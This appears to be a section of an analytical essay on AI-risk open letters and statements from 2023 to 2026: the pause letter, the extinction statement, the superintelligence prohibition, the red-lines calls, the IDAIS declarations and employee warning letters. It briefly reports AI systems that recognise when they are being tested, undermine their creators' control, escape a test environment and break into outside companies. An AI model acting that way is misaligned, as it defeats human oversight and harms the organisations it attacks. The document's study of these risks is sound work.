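Most of these measures would be useful against fraud or mass unemployment as well as against a runaway superintelligence. Several signers wanted the whole list without believing in extinction risk.

The six-month length of the pause fits badly with the rest of the letter. The organisers wrote in bold type that developers should build powerful AI systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, a condition with no end date. They expected their governance measures to take longer than six months, but the letter does not specify what companies should do if the pause ends before the safety rules are ready.

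### Who signed, and what they meant by it

When the letter reached the news on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signers. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) lists Bengio and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among them. Bengio's institute, Mila, publicised his signature the same day in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. According to Vice, some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

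Some of the early signatures were fake. Impostors had signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and LeCun, although the institute had told Vice that it verified every signer through direct contact. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people had then added names maliciously. Staff removed the false names, withheld new signatures until they had checked them, and announced an improved procedure.

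The total is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 signatures, but the institute claimed only "more than 30,000" in September 2023, and its page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Few people have signed since the first six months. The 50,000 figure may include signatures that staff later rejected. The institute announced that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed, but these figures do not show how many signers worked on AI. Its earlier lists were more informative about this. For example, about a third of the first 3,500 signers of the Asilomar Principles were AI or robotics researchers.

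Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Tegmark teaches, tried to find out what the early signers had meant. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer at MIT, asking each for a half-hour interview. Those without the time could fill in a form. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them in interviews, and the interviewees read and approved what the paper says about them.

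A large majority of the signers interviewed did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names would attract attention. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, by contrast thought that nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to try.

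Most of the interviewees brought up job losses. They also worried about false information, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that technology companies employ content moderators in poor countries for low wages and without psychological support. Critics of the letter accused its signers of neglecting such harms, but they were wrong about Winfield. The interviewees agreed that AI development was going too fast and that it should not be left entirely to the market.

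The sample is small and has too many people from MIT. It also leaves out the tens of thousands who signed after publication, who may have taken the text more literally. So the study cannot show what share of all signers wanted a pause. But if someone who wants OpenAI to carry on can sign a letter asking it to pause, the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause.

### Objections and replies

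Several critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, told Reuters that this was unclear, and Altman complained that the letter did not specify exactly where developers should pause. The organisers replied in their FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power. A pause could therefore cover all runs above a certain amount, which would be fairly practical because developers have to plan their computation before training starts. But the organisers gave no figure, and OpenAI had not published the amount it used for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate the threshold.

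A limit on computation also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same hardware. In April 2023 Altman said the age of giant models was over (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). When Albergotti asked whether smaller and more efficient models were an encouraging trend, Tegmark called them even more frightening and compared them to nuclear bombs that fit into a suitcase (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*).

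Andrew Ng objected to the pause on the day the letter made the news. He saw AI helping people in education, health care and food production, and did not want to delay that. He added that a moratorium was unrealistic without government enforcement, and that governments would set a terrible precedent by pausing technologies they do not understand. The organisers could answer his first point by saying that the letter left existing systems alone. The delay to future applications is harder to dismiss, since some of them would need stronger models.

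On enforcement, the organisers argued that only a handful of companies could train such systems and that these companies would probably welcome a pause. They reasoned that each company feared falling behind if it stopped alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. Peter Reiner, one of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, hoped the letter would give cautious companies "some cover". This is a sound explanation of why a company might join a pause that its rivals had also joined, but it does not explain how anyone would catch a company that cheated. Kahn noted at the time that the letter contained no method of verification.

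Tegmark told Albergotti in September that very few firms make the specialised chips, and that the data centres that hold them use megawatts of electricity and are visible from space. Governments could oblige chip makers to know who their big customers are. That would make large training runs hard to hide, but governments would first have to pass laws and hire inspectors. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, conceded in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The campaign against autonomous weapons is a discouraging example of how long governments can take. The institute reported that in September 2026, eleven years after the letter from Buenos Aires, ministers and United Nations officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty.

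The organisers' best precedent was in biology. In the 1970s scientists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. The research then resumed and made great progress. But those biologists worked mostly in universities and public laboratories, whereas OpenAI and Google in 2023 were racing each other to sell a product to millions of customers.

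Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China", according to the headline of Prakash (2023), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. The South China Morning Post reported that he instead wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss suitable guardrails. The letter's organisers argued in their FAQs that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that no country wins by being first to build a system it cannot control.

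The first answer holds only if the pause ends after six months. The letter called for "at least" that long, and its condition for resuming could have taken years to meet. The second depends on the next systems being uncontrollable, which Schmidt and others doubted. Tegmark made a better argument when he told Albergotti that China's government had cracked down harder on its own technology companies than America's had, because the Communist Party is afraid of losing power to anyone who builds a superintelligence. Aguirre pointed out to Axios that Chinese developers already needed official approval to release a chatbot, which shows that China can slow the release of AI products when it wants to. But the pause letter was about training, which a requirement to get finished chatbots approved does not limit.

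### What the companies did

No leading company agreed to pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). A spokesman for Anthropic told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate how to make AI safer and referred him to something the company had written earlier.

Altman gave a fuller response at an MIT event in April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and stressed that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he told the audience, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). If so, OpenAI, the letter's main subject, was for the time being already doing much of what the signers wanted. But they had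 asked for a public commitment that others could check, and Altman gave no date and no way to check his claim.

The rest of the industry sped up. Reviewing the following six months, Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun and reported that OpenAI had continued working on newer models while Meta and Amazon had moved resources into AI. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signer, complained in the institute's September statement that no major company had committed to being open about its training data. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had "if anything" accelerated, with vast investments in infrastructure for even larger models.

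The evidence shows that no company stopped and that spending rose, but not how fast the companies would have moved without the letter. The Decoder, a German news site, later went further and concluded that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace. In the spring of 2023, Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that he had no way of knowing.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had hurt its own cause. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and that they had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Hoffman's own company was competing to develop AI, but the other companies' indifference to the letter gives his point some support.

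Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He thought many people had been anxious about AI but had kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and he had mainly wanted to make it safe for them to ask whether the industry should slow down. Most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had hoped for something similar. The letter does not mention this aim, and a reader in March 2023 would have supposed that its organisers expected the companies to stop. By September, Aguirre was talking to Axios about "slowing down" development and had shifted his hopes to a summit the British government was planning for November.

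## Short statements for many signatures: the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Many people who signed the pause letter disagreed with much of it. Ten weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a warning that contained very little to dispute, with no footnotes, no list of measures and no request to stop anything.

### Why organisers chose a single sentence

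Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. Hendrycks had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because, he said, that "dilutes the message".

A long list of demands would reduce the number of signatures. Suppose that each demand puts off one potential signer in ten, independently of the others, and that nobody signs a letter containing a demand they reject. A letter with one demand then keeps 90% of its potential signers. One with seven, the number of policy measures in the pause letter, keeps 48%, and one with 30 keeps about 4%. Real losses are smaller, because people who dislike one regulation tend to dislike the others too, and some people sign despite their objections.

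The organisers also hoped to influence people who had kept quiet. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He thought that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The Center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. The sentence then reached the leading companies, where some employees signed it. An employee who signed after Hinton risked less ridicule than he had, and because the Center published hundreds of names at once, nobody had to go first in public. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the sentence, said its supporters hoped to bring the danger further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

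Such a list creates common knowledge only of what is in the text. From 30 May a researcher could know that hundreds of prominent people wanted the world to take extinction by AI seriously, but not how likely they thought it was, when it might happen or what they wanted anyone to do. DW pointed out the same day that the sentence did not describe the risks, estimate their severity, or identify a remedy or anyone responsible for one. The signers had different remedies in mind. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had just proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, while Bengio wanted to forbid AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals in the real world.

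### The 22 words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Mitigating a risk means making it smaller or less severe, which doesn't necessarily require removing the danger or halting development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore sign the 2023 statement and continue training models without contradicting themselves. The statement also doesn't specify who should do the mitigating. A company can sign it while arguing that it reduces the risk by building a safe model before a careless rival builds a dangerous one, and a campaigner can sign it while arguing that only a halt would reduce the risk.

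The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists, so Andreessen, who puts the probability at exactly zero, could not honestly sign the statement. LeCun, who puts it at under 0.01%, could have accepted that phrase, though evidently not the claim that mitigating the risk should be a priority. The statement does not specify how extinction might happen, whether because nobody can switch a system off or because a terrorist uses one to design a pathogen. In the press release, Hendrycks spoke of a threat from "future AIs", but the statement does not distinguish them from the systems of 2023.

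The extinction statement also had a narrower subject than the pause letter. Its organisers chose the most alarming outcome and left out others, such as mass unemployment, that more people already worried about. This choice made the headlines stronger, but it was also what critics complained about most.

The phrase "a global priority" makes reducing the risk one priority among several, without specifying funding or rank. A government can call something a priority without taking anything away from its other projects. The word "global" is more definite. Hendrycks argued in the press release that reducing the risk would require global action, and he asked for the same level of effort that countries had put into preventing nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported signers from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

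Hendrycks also drew a lesson from each comparison. Few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, he said, so he wanted institutions for AI in place before a disaster. He wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb. Both are arguments for preparing early, but they don't show that the evidence for the three dangers is equal. Historians can count the dead of past pandemics and of Hiroshima, while AI has no comparable record. Readers may easily assume that it does because the statement names all three dangers in one sentence.

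The 2023 statement compares the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but not with climate change, although the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed it. Commenters under *Statement on AI Extinction* argued about the omission. One was surprised by it because he thought climate change was the only major danger the world was handling well. He considered pandemics and nuclear war badly neglected, so treating AI like them did not reassure him. Another expected that Americans on both the left and the right would attack a comparison with climate change, the left because it seemed to belittle the climate and the right because it seemed to prove that AI risk was equally political. These were guesses by supporters, and the organisers may have had other reasons, but they show how adding one noun can make some people unwilling to sign.

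### Who signed, and who was missing

Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers on the first day. The Center sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and puts Hassabis and Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second. The scientists include Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. The other figures include Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, who once headed the United Nations' disarmament office. Their signatures show that concern had spread beyond computer science, but add little technical evidence.

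The press release also mentioned that no leader of Meta had signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made his opinion plain, so his absence is easy to interpret. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or from its partner Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was not among the early signers, and forum commenters wondered whether the organisers had failed to reach him or had thought him too controversial to ask. The Center has not published a list of the people it approached, so Amazon's executives may have refused, not cared or never been invited.

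The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. This was easier than for the pause letter because there were a few hundred well-known people to check, rather than tens of thousands of strangers.

### The reply to the charge of ignoring other risks

Critics immediately complained that the signers had overlooked AI's present harms, an objection the organisers had prepared for. In the press release, Hendrycks listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks and asked industry and governments to confront the danger to human existence as well. The preamble also begins by mentioning a broad range of urgent risks. But newspapers printed the one-sentence statement, which mentions no AI risk other than extinction.

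A week later the Center for AI Safety argued that different risks often have the same remedy, taking two examples from an open letter by the AI Now Institute. Making developers legally liable for what their systems do would cover harms from copyright infringement to chemical weapons. People who can override a system's decisions can correct a biased recommendation or stop a system that pursues its own goal. The Center had already endorsed several such proposals from researchers in AI ethics, which is better evidence of its intentions than a line in a preamble.

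Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to write the sentence and volunteered to collect signatures, traced present and future harms to the same two causes in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). The first is that developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. The second cause is competition without accountability, which leads organisations to deploy systems before testing them properly. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, let risk profiles from AI replace human judgement. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove them into poverty.

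Brauner and Chan proposed independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. The case for audits is the most convincing, since the same inspectors could check for bias and for a model's ability to copy itself. The health example fits less well because programmers could choose a better measure of need once researchers had noticed the error, whereas people who fear a loss of control fear an error that nobody can correct. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on the two kinds of harm sometimes differs. The other signers did not endorse these proposals by signing, because the one-sentence statement does not include them. Brauner and Chan also rejected the charge that the statement was marketing for AI companies, since most signers were academics who did not work for industry.

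### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to combine a short text with a demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has 30 words, eight more than the extinction statement. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two minimum conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

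The 2025 preamble begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring. It then lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and "potential human extinction". Someone who fears for jobs but thinks extinction is absurd can therefore support the prohibition. The 2023 organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the severe risks seriously, while the 2025 organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The 2025 signatures are good evidence of that opposition, but poor evidence of what the signers expect to happen.

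The 2025 call is stricter than it looks, because the signers rule out lifting the prohibition before scientists and the public agree but do not promise to lift it once they do. The prohibition also covers development, not just release. A developer cannot be sure before training a model whether it will outperform every human at essentially every cognitive task, so whoever enforced the prohibition would need to set a limit below that level, perhaps on computing power. The statement does not include such a limit or specify who should enact the prohibition.

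Signers disagreed about whether the conditions for lifting the prohibition could ever be met. Bengio, in the press release by Hardin, spoke of advancing "safely" toward superintelligence once scientists know how to design systems that cannot harm people. The actor Stephen Fry thought that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, and the prohibition would be permanent. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building it immoral as well as dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, put "for now" in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt seems to have had a different concern. He complained of AI that imitates people, grooms children and earns money from advertisements, and said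 that this was what the big companies meant by superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would leave most of the products that cause these present harms on the market.

Russell denied that the signers wanted "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. His reading makes sense by analogy with medicines. Companies may not sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, and people do not usually call that a ban. But companies may develop and test a medicine before approval, and the signers want to prohibit development itself. Russell also passed over the statement's requirement of public support. If scientists proved that superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want it, the prohibition would stand,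 so it cannot be only a safety measure.

The statement does not define a test for either requirement, including which scientists count or how many of them must agree. Even Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are far from agreeing about the danger. If "broad" means nine researchers in ten, a small group of pessimists could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, but if it means six in ten, governments would allow a technology that four in ten experts had not accepted as safe. Companies that want to build superintelligence also employ many of the researchers whose opinions would count. It is also unclear which public must support the technology. The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement, but a superintelligence would affect people everywhere, few of whom could vote in an American referendum.

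According to an autumn 2025 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others raised a related objection on social media, that the text gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium and that doing so would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Their answer is fair, since few experts would draft a treaty that nobody had asked for. But it works only if the signers still agree once they see a draft, and Bengio and Fry would probably want different treaties.

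### From Bannon to Rice

The range of signatories made the news. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* named Steve Bannon, a White House strategist under Donald Trump, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also signed. Bannon and Rice know no more than other laymen about whether engineers can control a superintelligence, but their signatures can show politicians that opposition to it is not limited to one party, which matters because the statement demands public support.

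The list also shows that making a demand can lose signers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, but none of them appears among the notable signers in the Future of Life Institute's press release or in its late-October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The newsletter does mention researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Company heads could endorse "mitigating" a risk, but a prohibition would forbid what several of their companies have announced as their goal.

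The total grew quickly and then almost stopped:

| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | more than 700 |
| 22 October 2025, later that day | more than 15,000 |
| End of October 2025 | about 65,000 |
| July 2026 | 71,390 |

The latest figure is more than twice the pause letter's total and includes 5,000 signatures from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. About nine tenths of the names arrived within ten days or so, while the statement was in the news. As with the pause letter, the first few hundred names show which prominent people agreed, while the tens of thousands after them mostly reflect the campaign's reach.

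### The call for red lines

A month earlier, during the United Nations General Assembly of September 2025, another coalition had addressed governments directly in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, produced the call. A red line is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI considered too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signers urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

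The signers warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but the text does not mention extinction. They also expect AI to become harder to control in the coming years. This range of warnings attracted people who otherwise had little in common, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Kate Crawford, a scholar known for her work on the labour and natural resources that AI uses. By 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations as signatories, including the Chinese AI company Z.ai. They invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and review each submission.

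The signers demand red lines but do not specify any. On the website, the organisers give examples, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, banning mass surveillance and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission, but they say the campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Diplomats will find it much harder to agree on surveillance than on nuclear launches, on which the United States and China reached agreement in 2024. The organisers gained signers by postponing the choice, and left the main disagreement to the negotiators.

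The deadline is the most specific part of the call and also the weakest. The signers want an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' timetable that year would end with a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or with a group of ministers launching them. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties that the organisers cite as precedents took years to negotiate. In their first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries, which is respectable work for two nonprofits but far short of a treaty with inspectors.

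### Statements by Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together a few dozen scientists and policy experts for two to four days to draft and sign a text. Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Four more followed, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. People who have argued over a text for days are more likely to mean every line than people who receive a finished sentence by email. But the participants are a small group chosen by the hosts, so their consensus does not show what other scientists think.

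At Oxford, 19 people signed a statement asking governments to register all models above a certain level of capability and to require outside audits. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines, with developers obliged to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the text in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ on the central claim. The signers write in English that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in Chinese they write that it will.

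The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced a list of lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

- No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
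- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

These lines are much more informative than the 22 words, because a reader can check some of them against events. The line on self-improvement requires human assistance as well as approval, so a company would cross it if its models did all the work of developing their successors and managers merely approved the result. Most of the lines concern what a system is able to do, so a developer can cross one before any harm occurs. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies in 2026, and anyone who denies that such systems have reached the line on cyberattacks has to argue that the damage they can do is not serious enough. The line that uses the word "unduly" is harder to check, because the word leaves room for almost any verdict.

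The signers put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by thorough testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries could enforce this by barring products from places whose rules fell short of a common standard. At Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed agreements between states to prepare for emergencies. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they also wanted developers to prove to their own national authorities that their systems would stay within the Beijing lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned about deception, writing that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate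 extreme risks*.

The London statement of April 2026 is about people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its main forecast that, on current trends, groups or individuals with minimal technical capacity will gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. The signers expected some damage whatever governments did. They recommended that governments and developers agree on legal thresholds of ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and that developers first give trusted defenders access to such models to repair weaknesses. They also expected biological attacks to become easier, but more slowly. Readers will be able to check the cyber forecast by April 2027, but they cannot check the extinction statement in this way.

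In the English text of the statement, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signers see "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake". The official Chinese translation on the same page changes this to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These figures are rhetoric rather than estimates, since they could shift tenfold in opposite directions without anyone noticing.

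The Chinese signatures are relevant to Eric Schmidt's objection that a pause would only help China, because they show that some of China's most senior AI scientists fear a loss of control and accept limits on their own field. The Beijing signers also included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. None of these signers can make commitments for the Chinese government. Officials who heard the proposal in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by one of the organisations behind the dialogues. Zhang later said that many governments had used the statements in making policy, "including China" (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)). As a founder of the dialogues, he was well placed to know,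 but he also had reason to think well of their influence, and he named no particular rule.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the extinction statement, the call for a prohibition, the call for red lines and at least two IDAIS texts, so adding up the lists counts them several times. Their repeated signatures do show how far their demands moved, from treating the risk of extinction as a priority in 2023 to prohibiting superintelligence in 2025.

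| Statement | Claim | Demand | Addressee | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI carries a risk of extinction, of unstated size | Make reducing it a global priority | Nobody named | More than 350 at launch, including three heads of leading AI companies |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades | Registration, audits, shutdown at red lines, a third of research budgets for safety | Governments and developers | 19 scientists and policy experts |
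| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or existential risks within our lifetimes | Five red lines, with the burden of proof on developers | Governments and developers | 24, including Chinese company heads |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | AI may soon far surpass human abilities and make many societal-scale risks worse | An international agreement in force by the end of 2026 | Governments | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |
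| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | None in the statement itself; concerns from job loss to extinction in the preamble | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Nobody named | 71,390 by July 2026, mostly members of the public |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Small groups will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year | Tests before release, restricted access, protection of critical infrastructure | States, especially the United States and China, and developers | Scientists and policy experts, including the four founders |

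## Letters and resignations from inside the AI companies

Probably few signers of the pause letter or the superintelligence statement have worked on the most powerful AI models. Since 2024, people who do work on them have published their own warnings in joint letters, resignation posts and replies to colleagues.

### Insiders as witnesses

Employees of frontier AI companies use new models before the public does, and some that are never released. They also hear what colleagues and managers say in private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now know when someone is testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish about such behaviour. Employees have less of an advantage in predicting what AI will do in 2030, because nobody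 has seen those systems yet.

Many employees hold shares in their company, which can give them a reason to warn the public or to keep quiet. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful might attract investors, as critics of the industry point out, but one that leads to strict regulation could drive investors away. Employees with unvested shares also have a reason to stay and keep quiet, because they lose those shares if they leave early.

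Staff may also have signed agreements that readers don't know about. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, commenters under the LessWrong copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* asked whether he had promised not to disparage the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed its standard exit agreement and had never addressed this publicly. The agreement did not stop him from warning about AI in general, since he gave alarming estimates of the risk in 2023. It may have affected what he wrote about OpenAI, and his readers had no reason to suspect that.

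### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees objected to such agreements in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed. Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Time. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, had recently left OpenAI. A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a new safety committee that included many of its own board members, according to VentureBeat.

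The signers listed risks from deeper inequality to human extinction, but their argument is about who can speak about those risks. They say the companies know things about their models and safeguards that nobody else does, and have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from doing so. Whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers involve nothing illegal.

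The signers asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding financial benefits that the critic has already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
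4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had begun to give way on the first point before the letter appeared. CNBC reported in May 2024 that the company was releasing former staff from their promises not to disparage it. On the second, OpenAI pointed to its existing anonymous hotline, but the signers wanted an independent channel. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also requires whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

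Staff have become much more outspoken since 2024. No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 letter by name, but in September 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote under their own names that AI could go terribly wrong. They mostly published opinions and forecasts, so their posts hardly tested the fourth principle, which concerns confidential facts. The 2024 letter contains no confidential facts either, so while it is good evidence that some employees were afraid to speak, it does not show what they would have said.

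### *Pacing the Frontier*

Two years later, a much larger group of employees from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller firms published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with the approval of two of their employers. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment.

They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The companies had published some grounds for this belief. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, though research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. Christiano (2026) notes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. He thinks it could take anywhere from several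 months to several years.

The signers see "a real risk" that AI development will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Christiano's explanation resembles Good's 1965 argument, but Christiano makes his conclusion conditional on the assumption that Chalmers identified. He says six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade if the feedback from better AI researchers to better AI is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. He calls the evidence on that condition "very uncertain".

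The signers also write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A company that slows while its rival races loses customers and influence, and the rival builds the dangerous system anyway. If the rival slows, the company wins the market by continuing to race. Each therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does, unless it can verify that its rival has slowed and can penalize cheating.

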